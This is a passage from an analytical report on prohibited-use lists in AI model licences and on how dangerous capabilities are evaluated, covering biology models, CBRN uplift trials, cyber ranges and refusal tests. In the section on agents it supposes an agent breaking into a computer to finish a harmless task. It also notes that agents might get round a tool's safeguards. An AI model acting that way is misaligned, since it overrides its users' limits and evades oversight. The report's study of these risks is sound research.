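Inheritance explains copying within a family of models, but not how a list gets copied from a text model to an unrelated image model. The 2024 study's evidence on this comes from four half-hour interviews with people who had released language models, code models, robotics software or computer vision software under licences of this kind. One of them, a machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur, said that licensing was "not our expertise, and would have required resources that we didn't have". Another had decided against modifying an existing open-source licence because users would struggle to tell the two versions apart. Interviewees liked the idea of making a licence by ticking boxes.

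Four people can't represent tens of thousands of repositories, and all four had worked on prominent projects. But if those teams lacked legal help, a student uploading their first model is unlikely to have more.

McDuff and colleagues designed a licence generator to meet this need, and the RAIL Initiative put it online in March 2024. Users make three choices. The first is whether to allow research use only, open use or something more proprietary. The second is whether the licence covers a model, source code, an application or some combination. The third is which of 15 optional restrictions to add to the ten mandatory ones.

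By May 2025, people had used the generator to make 308 licences, not counting obvious tests. According to McDuff and colleagues, half of the users customised their clauses, so the other half apparently accepted the standard ten. The same ten clauses appear in licences for language models and for systems that recognise salmon, drive cars, observe the Earth and build 3D objects.

The choice of the ten mandatory clauses is somewhat circular, because McDuff and colleagues selected them by examining existing licences. They had sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types, and two of the seven were the BigScience licence and a licence for code models inspired by it. A clause that one developer had copied from another therefore counted twice. A clause's popularity with drafters can't establish that it suits a different kind of model, such as a salmon detector.

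The optional clauses are better evidence that people can tailor a list when a tool makes it easy. Users added more restrictions for models than for source code. They often chose clauses against deception and malware, but seldom the one on activities that risk death or bodily harm. McDuff and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imagine a text generator leading to such harm. If they are right, users matched the list to what they imagined the model could do, since the tool doesn't require them to test it.

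### How much wording do licences share?

The 2025 study also compared the text of the restrictions in different licences by measuring the percentage of bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words, that two licences have in common. The phrase "harm minors in any way" contains four bigrams: "harm minors", "minors in", "in any" and "any way". McDuff and colleagues found almost identical text in some pairs of licences, and most licences overlapped by at least 10% with at least one other.

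A 10% overlap is weak evidence of copying, because any two documents about forbidden uses will share word pairs such as "use the" and "or otherwise", and the study doesn't report how much unrelated contracts overlap. The near-identical pairs of documents are much stronger evidence, and they are consistent with the cluster of similar lists that Klyman found among users of Responsible AI Licenses.

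The measure also misses rules that match in meaning but not in wording. McDuff and colleagues cite the harassment clauses of BigScience, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma as an example of similar restrictions. BigScience forbids users to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", while Meta forbids them to promote or facilitate "the harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying of individuals". These two clauses share no bigrams.

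A high bigram-overlap score can also mislead. BLOOM's list and Stable Diffusion's would overlap almost completely, because 10 of the 11 surviving clauses are identical and the missing impersonation clause is only seven words long. For anyone whose face appears in a fake photograph, that clause is the main difference between the two licences. Bigram overlap detects copying well but gives no weight to what the developer left out.

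### One list for everything, and lists made to fit

Company-wide policies such as Stability AI's have the same effect as copying, because one text covers both language models and image generators. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body, also offers researchers one standard licence for the code and trained models behind any paper it accepts, as announced in AAAI's *RAIL License* (2023).

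In a more extreme case, the small software project ccBT (2025), which makes a program for the file-sharing system BitTorrent, used the generator in October 2025 to produce a licence with 24 restrictions, almost as many as the generator offers. They forbid using the program for warfare, crime prediction, medical advice or altering a person's voice. No specific clause mentions piracy, the most obvious misuse of file-sharing software, so only the catch-all ban on breaking the law covers it.

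The project's licensing page also tells users to comply with two licences that conflict. The generated licence forbids distribution and modification, but ccBT also releases the program under version 2 of the GNU General Public License, which lets people use it for any purpose, modify it and pass it on. A developer who uses a template to avoid writing clauses still has to check whether they make sense for the product.

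Other developers have changed the list to suit the model. BigCode, which makes models for writing software, started from BigScience's general version and added a ban on generating malware. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* gives the example of someone retraining a model on known malicious code to produce more. BigCode also kept the duty to disclose machine generation and explained that a coding assistant must make clear to its users that a model wrote the code. These changes took one new clause and a paragraph of explanation, and Stable Diffusion needed the same kind of adaptation.

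The licence for GRID, a robotics platform, differs further from the terms most licences share. McDuff and colleagues compared seven licences and found that GRID's has a weapons clause, which BigScience's lacks, but no clause on medical advice. A roboticist they interviewed said that machines acting in the physical world need terms about injury and property damage, which other licences did not have. SIL International, which works on minority languages, also wrote its own licence for language models that represent indigenous languages, to prevent uses that could harm the communities who speak them.

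In each of these cases, somebody who knew what the system did asked how it could hurt people. BigCode kept BigScience's entire list, which shows that developers can tailor a list without starting over. The inherited clauses may not all suit a code model, although such a model could at least write a program that screens asylum claims.

### The case for standard wording

Lawyers and developers have good reasons to reuse text. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, argues that restrictions passed "from license to license" will eventually become a norm that everyone in the field knows. The MIT licence for open-source software is a precedent. Most programmers know roughly what it allows without rereading it, and giving each project its own version would help nobody. McDuff and colleagues agree that having many slightly different licences confuses users and makes the licences less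 effective.

This argument supports identical texts but works against nearly identical ones, which copying has often produced. Sonar, a software company, describes the group of licences that includes BLOOM's and Stable Diffusion's as "similar, but not identical". The *BigScience Open RAIL-M* and the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* have almost the same title and mostly the same clauses, but only the first mentions deepfakes by name. A user who has learned one is likely to be wrong about the other, whereas a licence that looked completely different would at least prompt people to read it.

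The claim about enforcement is harder to assess. A court ruling on one clause would help settle the meaning of every copy, and common wording also makes licences easier to search for across millions of repositories. But in 2025, McDuff and colleagues still described these clauses as untested in court.

Copying a list also copies its drafting mistakes. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Mitchell (2023) says the inheritance clause requires developers to make the restrictions enforceable, but not to enforce them. It is also unclear who may enforce them. If a company adapts a BigScience model and one of its users harasses somebody with it, Mitchell can't tell from the text whether BigScience or the victim could sue. The same sentence appears in BLOOM's licence, the general version and Stable Diffusion's licence, so the ambiguity affects every model that inherited it.

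Copying can also spread corrections. BLOOM's licence told users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. The RAIL Initiative explains that BigScience meant this for emergencies, such as a critical failure in an older version, but the clause didn't say so. Stable Diffusion's licence repeated the clause, and users worried that they would have to adopt every update, even a worse one. A revised template, OpenRAIL++-M, then removed the requirement, and so did BigCode. Developers who use the new template get the correction even if they don't know about the problem, but the requirement remains in licences that still use the older text.

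One defence of copying a list whole is that a clause that doesn't fit the model now may fit a later version. Stable Diffusion's restrictions cover derivatives, and anyone can retrain the weights. If a company trained the model to mark tumours on scans, the ban on interpreting medical results would apply at once, without anyone having to foresee that use or amend the licence. If CompVis had trimmed the list to fit the original model, it would not have covered that use. Developers of open-weight models can't revise the terms on copies that people have already downloaded, so they have some reason to write terms for models that don't exist yet.

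The defence is much weaker when another part of the system performs the prohibited task. A police force that wanted to profile people from their writing would use a language model. It might add Stable Diffusion to illustrate the reports, but a ban in the image generator's licence wouldn't be a useful safeguard, because the force could leave out the pictures. The ban would matter in the language model's licence.

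A broad clause can also forbid too much. The medical clause in Stable Diffusion's licence has no exceptions, so it would ban the tumour-marking tool even if a regulator had approved it and a radiologist checked every result. Some later licences avoid this. ccBT's licence, generated in 2025, permits medical use with professional oversight and the required certification, although ccBT is a file-sharing program, so the exception is of little use to it.

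The need to plan for future models also doesn't explain why Stable Diffusion's list kept a ban on medical interpretation but not one on impersonation. If uncertainty about later versions is a reason to keep the medical ban, it is a stronger reason to keep the impersonation ban, because it was already obvious that people would use an image generator to make pictures of other people. Breadth is a good argument for adding the missing clauses to the standard set, but only a fair one for keeping the irrelevant clauses.

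McDuff and colleagues propose a compromise, "standardized customization", in which developers choose clauses from a fixed menu but keep the standard wording. The generator works this way and is designed to display icons at the top of each licence showing which areas the chosen clauses cover. That would make a missing clause easier to notice than it was in Stable Diffusion's licence.

The generator still has no question about what kind of output the model produces. It distinguishes a model from source code but treats a voice model and a weather model alike. Adding that question could fix part of this, since a developer who chose "images" might then see the clauses on likeness and disclosure first, with text profiling left unticked. The inheritance clause would need a matching exception, so that the studio with the wallpaper model could drop the ban on processing asylum claims. The licensor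 would need evidence of what the retrained model can do before it could safely grant such an exception.

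## Which capabilities do the lists leave out?

All 30 lists in Klyman's survey forbid breaking the law, so a developer who also names fraud is forbidding it twice. Klyman counts more than 40 of the 127 categories as concerning content that may be illegal anyway. Omitting a use therefore leaves a gap only if naming it would do something that the general ban on crime does not.

When a list names a prohibited use, users who don't know the law can learn that the use isn't allowed. This works imperfectly because people may use several models a day, each with a different list, and Klyman expects those differences to cause accidental misuse.

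A specific ban also helps engineers build safeguards, because they can collect training examples of malware but not of "anything illegal". OpenAI removed some erotic content that violated its usage policies from GPT-4's training data and trained the model to refuse requests for illicit advice. The risks that Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid match headings in that model's licence. Klyman argues that developers put less work into refusals for uses that few lists mention, and lack the data to build filters for subjects such as self-harm. These examples don't prove that the bans led to the safeguards, since the same concern could have led developers to adopt both.

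Whether a list names a use matters most when that use is legal. In January 2024, OpenAI reportedly deleted the ban on "military and warfare" from its policy to make partnerships with armed forces easier. Because military work is legal, the deletion changed what customers could do.

Biology has a similar problem. The biosecurity researchers Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) write in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that oversight of dangerous biology has depended on things institutions can see, such as research proposals, laboratory protocols, shipments and orders for synthetic DNA. Someone who has only used a model to design a sequence hasn't yet produced most of these. A catch-all clause covers only what the law behind it covers, and much of this oversight starts after the model has produced the design.

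### Models that design proteins and genomes

Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released the genome model Evo 2 in February 2025. Its scientists trained the model on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, from more than 128,000 genomes. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), Evo 2 can design genomes as long as those of simple bacteria. Arc published the weights, the code and the training data. Arc Institute's *evo2_7b*, the download page for one version, lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which forbids no uses.

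That matters because AI models like this one can help write the genome of a working virus. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the first year, describes a laboratory test of 285 AI-designed genomes for a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Sixteen (about 6%) produced phages that reproduced and inhibited the intended bacteria without affecting unrelated strains. The genome has only 11 genes, phages don't infect people, and the researchers hope to use them to treat infections.

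Arc tried to make Evo 2 bad at dangerous uses instead of forbidding them. It left any pathogen that infects humans or other complex organisms out of the training data. Trump and colleagues report that the omission weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses. This shrank C, the set of harmful uses the model can help with, which leaves less for a list to cover. But anyone with the weights can recover the ability by training the model further on the missing data, a weakness of such safeguards that Epoch AI warns about in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*.

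EvolutionaryScale, which developed the protein model ESM3, does have a list of prohibited uses, but its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) has no clause that names weapons, toxins or pathogens. Many of the bans would suit any website, such as those on forging message headers, running open proxies and using too much bandwidth. The policy also forbids any use that the company considers "dangerous, harmful, or otherwise objectionable", which covers more than crime but gives users little idea of which uses that includes.

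One rule that does fit the product requires users to disclose any work on a "Sequence of Concern", a term biosecurity specialists use for genetic sequences linked to toxins or dangerous pathogens. EvolutionaryScale may then limit their access. For this kind of model, a duty to disclose may work better than a flat ban, because vaccine researchers have good reasons to study dangerous sequences. But the rule depends on users being honest or on the company seeing what they do, which it can't once they have downloaded the weights.

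The licence for the downloadable version of ESM3 is much more specific about commerce. EvolutionaryScale's *Community License Agreement* prohibits commercial use, training rival models on the outputs, and any use in discovering or developing a drug. It also incorporates the general policy, but neither document has a clause about looking for poisons. EvolutionaryScale's *Cambrian Inference Clickthrough License Agreement* incorporates the same policy, so the gap carried over to other models.

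The research organisation Biohub now maintains the ESM models, and its written policy fills the gap. Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids users to identify or reconstruct sequences of concern, or to do research related to biological or chemical weapons. It also has clauses on hate speech, malware and unlicensed legal advice, though a model that outputs protein sequences can hardly help with any of these.

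The policy may not bind people who download the models. Biohub dated it 27 May 2026, the day it announced the protein models ESMC and ESMFold2 (Biohub, 2026). On the page where people get the code, *A world model of protein biology*, Biohub places both models under the MIT licence, which allows any use, and then asks users to follow the policy. The policy applies to "Services", a word that seems to include models, so Biohub could argue that downloaders have agreed to it. But someone who received a copy under the MIT licence and never used Biohub's website would have a good argument that they had not.

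| Model | Licence on the weights | Named ban on biological misuse | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, open version (2024) | Non-commercial | None, but users must disclose work on sequences of concern | Training data without certain viral and other pathogen sequences |
| Evo 2 (February 2025) | Apache 2.0 | None | Training data without pathogens of humans and other complex organisms |
| ESMC and ESMFold2 (May 2026) | MIT | Yes, in a separate policy that may not bind downloaders | Risk assessment before release, plus filters for controlled pathogens and toxins on Biohub's own platform |

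These three are among the more careful releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, catalogued 1,196 biological AI models released since September 2024, including general-purpose language models. Only 3.2% had any documented safeguard, such as a filter, a limit on access or pruned training data. The figure was 95% for the leading language models and 1.4% for everything else. Those percentages imply that about 17 of roughly 1,170 specialised biology models had a safeguard, and that about six of those 17 filtered their training data. An earlier Epoch AI count, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, also found safeguards on fewer than 3% of models.

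The true share may be somewhat higher. Epoch used a language model to extract most of the data from scientific papers, then checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard. This check would catch safeguards recorded by mistake, but not those a developer described only on a website. The count is also a poor measure of danger. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that a catalogue doesn't necessarily show what a model enables, and that size is a poor guide because larger biological models don't consistently perform better. Many of the 1,170 may be harmless. Nobody has published a test for most of them, so C is unknown, as is the share of it that the terms don't cover.

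### Open weights without a list

General-purpose models with downloadable weights can also come without restrictions. The table shows the terms on the weights, not on a company's chatbot or paid service.

| Date | Release | Licence | Prohibited-use list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | DeepSeek's own model licence, later used for V2 and V3 | Custom | Yes, 11 entries |
| 2024 | Google's first Gemma models | Custom | Yes |
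| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | No |
| As of May 2025 | Meta's Llama, MiniMax-01, Tencent's Hunyuan-large | Custom | Yes |
| As of May 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral, IBM's Granite, Microsoft's Phi | Standard open source | No |
| April 2026 | Google's Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | No |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 (preview) | MIT | No |

The two rows for May 2025 come from the later study by McDuff and colleagues, who sorted whole families of models. Individual releases can differ from their family, as with Alibaba's Qwen-VL, which had a custom licence.

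DeepSeek dropped its restrictions as its models improved. According to its earlier licence (DeepSeek, 2023), the company added them so that it could act if people misused the model. Nine of the 11 restrictions correspond to entries in Stable Diffusion's licence. DeepSeek left out that licence's clauses on medical advice and law enforcement, although both cover things a text model can do. It added bans on military use and on content that regulators consider inappropriate. *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, records that V2 and V3 came under this licence.

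DeepSeek (2025) released R1 under the MIT licence "for clear open access" and described its performance as on par with OpenAI's o1. A later post in *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a new release of V3 also moved to the MIT licence. V4 followed in April 2026. Willison (2026) writes in *DeepSeek V4* that the larger version of V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, was probably the biggest open-weight model at the time, and that DeepSeek's own paper put it about three to six months behind the leading closed models.

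The 2023 list named neither biological weapons nor hacking, so on those subjects the move to the MIT licence removed only the general ban on illegal use. The clearest change is that the MIT licence allows military use, which the old licence forbade "in any way".

Google followed a similar course. Its *Gemma Terms of Use* bound users of earlier Gemma models to a separate prohibited-use policy. *Gemma 4* (2026) announced Google's most capable open models so far, which were also the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0. Google said that developers need autonomy, control and clarity, and should be able to build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". OpenAI had chosen Apache 2.0 for its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

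Competition is a more likely reason for developers to loosen their terms than the increased strength of their models. Klyman notes that a client's cautious lawyers may recommend a model without use restrictions over one that has them, and by 2025 they could choose Qwen, DeepSeek or Mistral. Neither DeepSeek in its notice nor Google in its announcement justified the change by saying that the new models are safer. These companies dropped the list for models that could do more than the ones it had covered.

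Whether a list applies to a model can also depend on how a customer gets the weights. A reply in *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, explains that people who use Gemma 4 through Google's service must follow its prohibited-use policy, unlike those who download the weights. Klyman's survey counts 38 prohibited uses for Mistral but also gives its Mixtral-8x7B as an example of a model with no list. Both entries are correct because the 38 are in the terms for Mistral's hosted services, while the weights are under Apache 2.0. NVIDIA offers Evo 2 under its own licence and makes users responsible for obeying the law. In each case the capability is the same and only P changes, so a list can describe a company's service well without covering the unsupervised copies, which are the model's most dangerous form.

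A model with open weights can still have a prohibited-use list that fits it well. Krea wrote one specifically for the downloadable versions of its Krea 2 image models. Its ten entries include intimate images of real people made without consent, deceptive deepfakes, digital replicas that violate someone's rights, and removing watermarks. It also forbids users to deceptively pass off outputs as human work. The list covers much of what was in the impersonation and disclosure clauses that CompVis dropped from Stable Diffusion's licence. Only the ban on military applications, such as targeting systems, looks out of place for an image generator.

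### Agents

Many of the verbs in these lists, such as "generate", "disseminate", "promote" and "defame", are about content. An agent is a system in which a model also acts, by browsing, running code or operating other software over many steps. The ordinary bans still apply to people who use agents, so a policy that prohibits hacking bars them from having a model carry out an attack as well as write one. But the lists seldom cover how people may run an agent, including how long it may work without anyone checking, which accounts and how much money it may use, and whether it may start other agents.

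Some clauses do cover part of this.

| Policy | Nearest clause to a rule for agents | Would it cover an agent that deletes a stranger's files? |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs (as surveyed in 2024) | No automatic posting where more than 100 people may see the result | No |
| DeepSeek's model licence (2023) | No fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights or create a binding obligation | Perhaps, if deleting them counts as such a decision |
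| Biohub (2026) | No automated decisions that directly affect people in fields such as employment, health and housing, unless a qualified professional reviews them | No |

AI21's rule is the easiest to follow because it gives a number, but it covers only publishing. Klyman found bans on automated posting at four other developers.

DeepSeek's clause, which has the same wording as BLOOM's, is both too narrow and too broad. It works well for a program that refuses loans or benefits. Read literally, it also bans an agent that buys a train ticket without asking, because a purchase creates a binding obligation. Few people would call that misuse, and companies now sell agents partly to handle such errands.

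Biohub's version is better because it allows automation as long as a person reviews the decision. The same policy forbids users from combining outputs with other tools, data or methods "for any prohibited purposes". This clause comes closer than the others to describing how an agent works. It makes clear that a harmless-looking output can be one step in a forbidden project, but it doesn't ban any new uses.

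All of these clauses are also addressed to the user. If an agent given a harmless task breaks into a computer because that is the quickest way to finish, the user didn't ask for the break-in and may not know about it. Many terms make users responsible for whatever the model produces, so the developer could probably still close the account. But a rule about how people may use a model is a poor way to prevent something that nobody chose.

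Agents also widen the gap in biology. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, reports that agents built on language models can already choose and operate several biological tools at a basic level. An agent could reduce the expertise a person needs by explaining which tool suits a task, preparing the input and interpreting output that isn't in ordinary language. The Forum also considers whether agents might replicate a restricted tool or get around its safeguards.

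When an AI agent operates a genome model such as Evo 2, it is unclear whose list applies. If the agent runs on Claude, Anthropic's weapons clauses cover the whole project, including any step where the agent operates Evo 2. If it runs on DeepSeek V4, which anyone can download under the MIT licence, neither model has any prohibited uses. When both models have a list, Klyman finds it unclear how to combine them.

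Trump and colleagues think the riskiest future systems may simply link ordinary-looking steps, such as searching, designing, simulating and troubleshooting, and that reviewers should therefore examine the whole chain. A list written for one model can't easily cover the whole chain, because the danger may come from the combination and the list's writer considered only one part.

### When leaving out the list is a choice

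A developer may have good reasons to publish a model without restrictions. The most common argument is that a list of prohibited uses can't be enforced once people have downloaded the weights. McDuff and colleagues, who support licences with such lists, accept that tools for tracking whether people follow them are "severely lacking". Software that can detect licensed code in a project cannot easily detect what the project is for.

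This argument is strongest for the worst harms. Someone willing to commit mass murder with a pathogen won't stop because it would breach a contract, so a bioweapons clause on Evo 2 would probably have deterred almost none of these people. Removing pathogens from the training data at least gave them more work to do. The argument is weaker for lesser harms by ordinary businesses, such as covert surveillance, because companies tend to check licence terms.

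Other developers object on principle to any prohibited-use list, even one that matches what the model can do. The open-source movement holds that people should be free to run software for any purpose. Restrictions can also hinder safety research. Klyman cites a study that found none of seven major developers fully exempted researchers from their acceptable use policies. Biohub's policy forbids testing the safeguards for any purpose that "could enable misuse or harm", and a published account of a weakness might enable either. Some teams that release research models may leave out a list so that outsiders can attack the models and report what they find.

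A developer might also publish no list because it considers the model low-risk. Klyman suggests this for some research models, which have weaker abilities or few users. Databricks released MPT-30B without a list but warned people not to deploy it without further training. Customers may have accepted restrictions in private contracts, so a missing public list doesn't always mean every use is allowed.

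The low-risk defence needs evidence, and some developers have it. Biohub assessed each part of its May 2026 release, tested how much the models would help with tasks relevant to misuse, and compared them with existing open models before deciding to publish the weights. Epoch also names Evo 2 among the few biology models whose developers assessed and tested the risks before release. Both permissive licences look like considered decisions, whether or not they were right.

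Epoch found a documented risk assessment for 2.5% of the models in its catalogue, or about 30. Leading language models account for 60% of those, which leaves about a dozen specialised biology models with an assessment. For more than a thousand others, there is no published evidence that anyone assessed the risk before choosing the terms.

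## How do evaluators find out what a model can do?

Evaluators need a dangerous-capability evaluation to decide which harmful uses belong in C. It tests whether a model could give serious help towards a severe harm, regardless of what the model's policy prohibits.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane and colleagues argued that developers should test whether a model can cause extreme harm and, separately, whether it tends to use that ability. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on skills including persuasion and hacking in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. Recent results are much less reassuring. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in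 many well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tests models from several companies, sometimes before release.

### From a threat to a threshold

An evaluation usually needs a threat model, a task that stands in for the harm, an effort to get the model's best work, a comparison with people who don't have the model, and a threshold for concern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes all five in a test Amazon ran on an unreleased model. The test covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

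A threat model specifies who might misuse an AI model and what they want to achieve. For three of the four kinds of weapon, Amazon assumed a lone attacker with $7,500 who wants to cause at least 100 casualties. The nuclear scenario involved a smuggler with $75,000. Amazon recruited participants with limited knowledge of the subject. Biology participants, for instance, must have taken at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the field. The results therefore don't show whether the model would help a trained biologist.

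Evaluators can't let anyone build a weapon, so they need a safer test. Amazon had 527 people write attack plans, and 67 experts scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. The experts did not know which writers had used the model. Their scores are predictions, since nobody tried to carry out a plan, and a plan that experts rate highly may fail in practice.

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Evaluators may write better prompts, supply tools, switch off safeguards or train the model further. In Amazon's study, participants wrote their own prompts, so the results partly depend on how well they used the model. Amazon tried to spread participants who had used language models before evenly across its groups.

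The baseline shows what people can do without the model. One of Amazon's groups wrote plans with only a search engine, and another used the model from the start. A third group wrote plans with the search engine on the first day and revised them with the model on the second. This let Amazon measure how much the model helped people write a new plan and how much it helped them improve an existing one. The second measurement is weaker because nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from having another day.

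Amazon decided in advance that an improvement would count as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans.

| Type of weapon | Model-assisted work that experts rated expert-level or better | Material uplift? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

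The chemical and radiological results show why the baseline matters. The model's instructions were about equally good in both cases, but only the radiological instructions made people's plans materially better than a search engine did. An evaluator who looked only at output quality would have flagged all four, because Amazon's threshold for expert-level instruction was 10%.

A model can give some help and still get a "No" in the last column. A rise from 10% to 19% would nearly double the estimated chance of success but still fall short of the required ten percentage points. For model-assisted biological plans, the lowest of the experts' average estimates of successful delivery was 7%, so on that estimate the model could not have met the threshold even if unassisted plans had scored zero. The rule would also miss a model that helped greatly with new plans but not with revisions. This can happen,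 since Gupta and colleagues found that the two comparisons moved in opposite directions for at least one type of weapon.

Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon then trained the model further against the dangerous requests and made content moderation stricter, and that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested. Both safeguards affect what the model will do when asked, so the retest is not good evidence that the model had lost the underlying ability.

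### How large is the uplift, and how sure can anyone be?

"Uplift" can refer to several different measurements. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label for studies because it doesn't specify the design, the quantity being estimated or the direction of the effect. A common measure is the risk ratio:

Risk ratio = success rate with the model / success rate without it

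A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the success rate.

The research group Active Site ran the largest public trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The group recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 access to language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

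Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure of success was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

| Measure | With models | Internet only | Risk ratio | Uncertainty |
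|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A typical task, estimated from all the tasks together | n/a | n/a | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

On the main measure, people with models did slightly worse, but the interval is so wide that models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, the ratio of success rates would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

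Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% would succeed without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help.

The other rows suggest a modest benefit, though each has a weakness. If models made no difference to growing cells, a gap this large in their favour would still turn up about 6% of the time. The result for regular attenders looks stronger, but it excludes 25 people who had been randomly assigned to a group, and those who stayed may differ between the groups. The pooled analysis gives an 86% probability that models help with a typical task, but Hong and colleagues chose it after seeing how few people had finished. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers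 tracked.

A second study used models from the same period but had people work at a computer, and found far more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and programming problems. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score, although the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

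The sample was small. Ten people without a science background did the written tests, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 people with programming experience did the rest. Still, the effect is large even at the bottom of the interval.

The two ratios, 4.16 and 1.42, measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable. They most likely differ so much because a model can answer someone's questions but can't do the lab work for them. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. "Biology" is therefore too broad to be a single entry in C in the test of fit, since a model may give material help with designing an experiment but little with carrying it out.

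Both studies also tested models that are now well over a year old, so their results are good evidence about how to measure uplift but can't set an upper limit on what current models add.

### Measuring hacking against human experts

Evaluators can test hacking more directly than biology, because a model can attack a simulated computer network without harming anyone. The model can also do the whole task itself, so evaluators often compare its speed with a human expert's instead of comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

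AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. A task's length is the time an expert would need to complete it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others.

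In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, which is almost a threefold increase in a year. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and takes 32 steps.

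| Cyber range | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts | No success reported |

With only ten attempts per model, the results on The Last Ones don't establish that Mythos Preview is the better attacker. The 95% intervals (Wilson's method) run from about 31% to 83% for six successes and from 11% to 60% for three. This uncertainty hardly matters for deciding whether a use belongs in C, because an attacker can try again, so a model that succeeds three times in ten is already useful.

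Ranges show what a model can do to a small, undefended network. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI notes that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. A model that succeeds on a range might still fail to break into a well-run bank.

Developers use results like these to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, which takes judgement as well as scores. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published in August 2026, OpenAI said that, based on tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level. When it released the model in September, it said that Astra had reached that level. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for severe harms, because proof might come only after an attack. It also means that a model can officially cross a threshold before anyone has shown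 that it has the ability.

Outsiders often can't check these decisions. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2025 review that compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a proposed reporting standard and found that none fully met it.

### Refusal tests measure something else

Many safety scores come from refusal tests, which check whether a model declines forbidden requests. They measure willingness, not ability.

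Several of these tests take their categories from prohibited-use lists. For AIR-Bench 2024, Zeng and colleagues sorted the rules in eight government regulations and 16 company policies into 314 categories of risk. They then wrote 5,694 prompts to see which requests a model would refuse. This is a good way to check whether a model refuses what companies and governments say they don't want. But if no policy or regulation mentions a harmful use, the test has no prompts about it.

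A refusal score can differ widely from a capability score. In a hypothetical example, Model A refuses all 100 requests for help with a cyberattack, but gives working help on 90 of them with its safeguards off. Model B refuses none of them and gives working help on two.

| | Refusal score | Working help with safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 90% |
| Model B | 0% | 2% |

On the refusal test, Model A gets the best possible safety score and Model B gets the worst. Yet a criminal who stole the weights or found a way around the safeguards would much rather have Model A, because Model B refuses nothing but its answers are mostly useless. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are a real example of how refusal scores can differ from capability. They share one underlying model but would get different refusal scores on questions about hacking.

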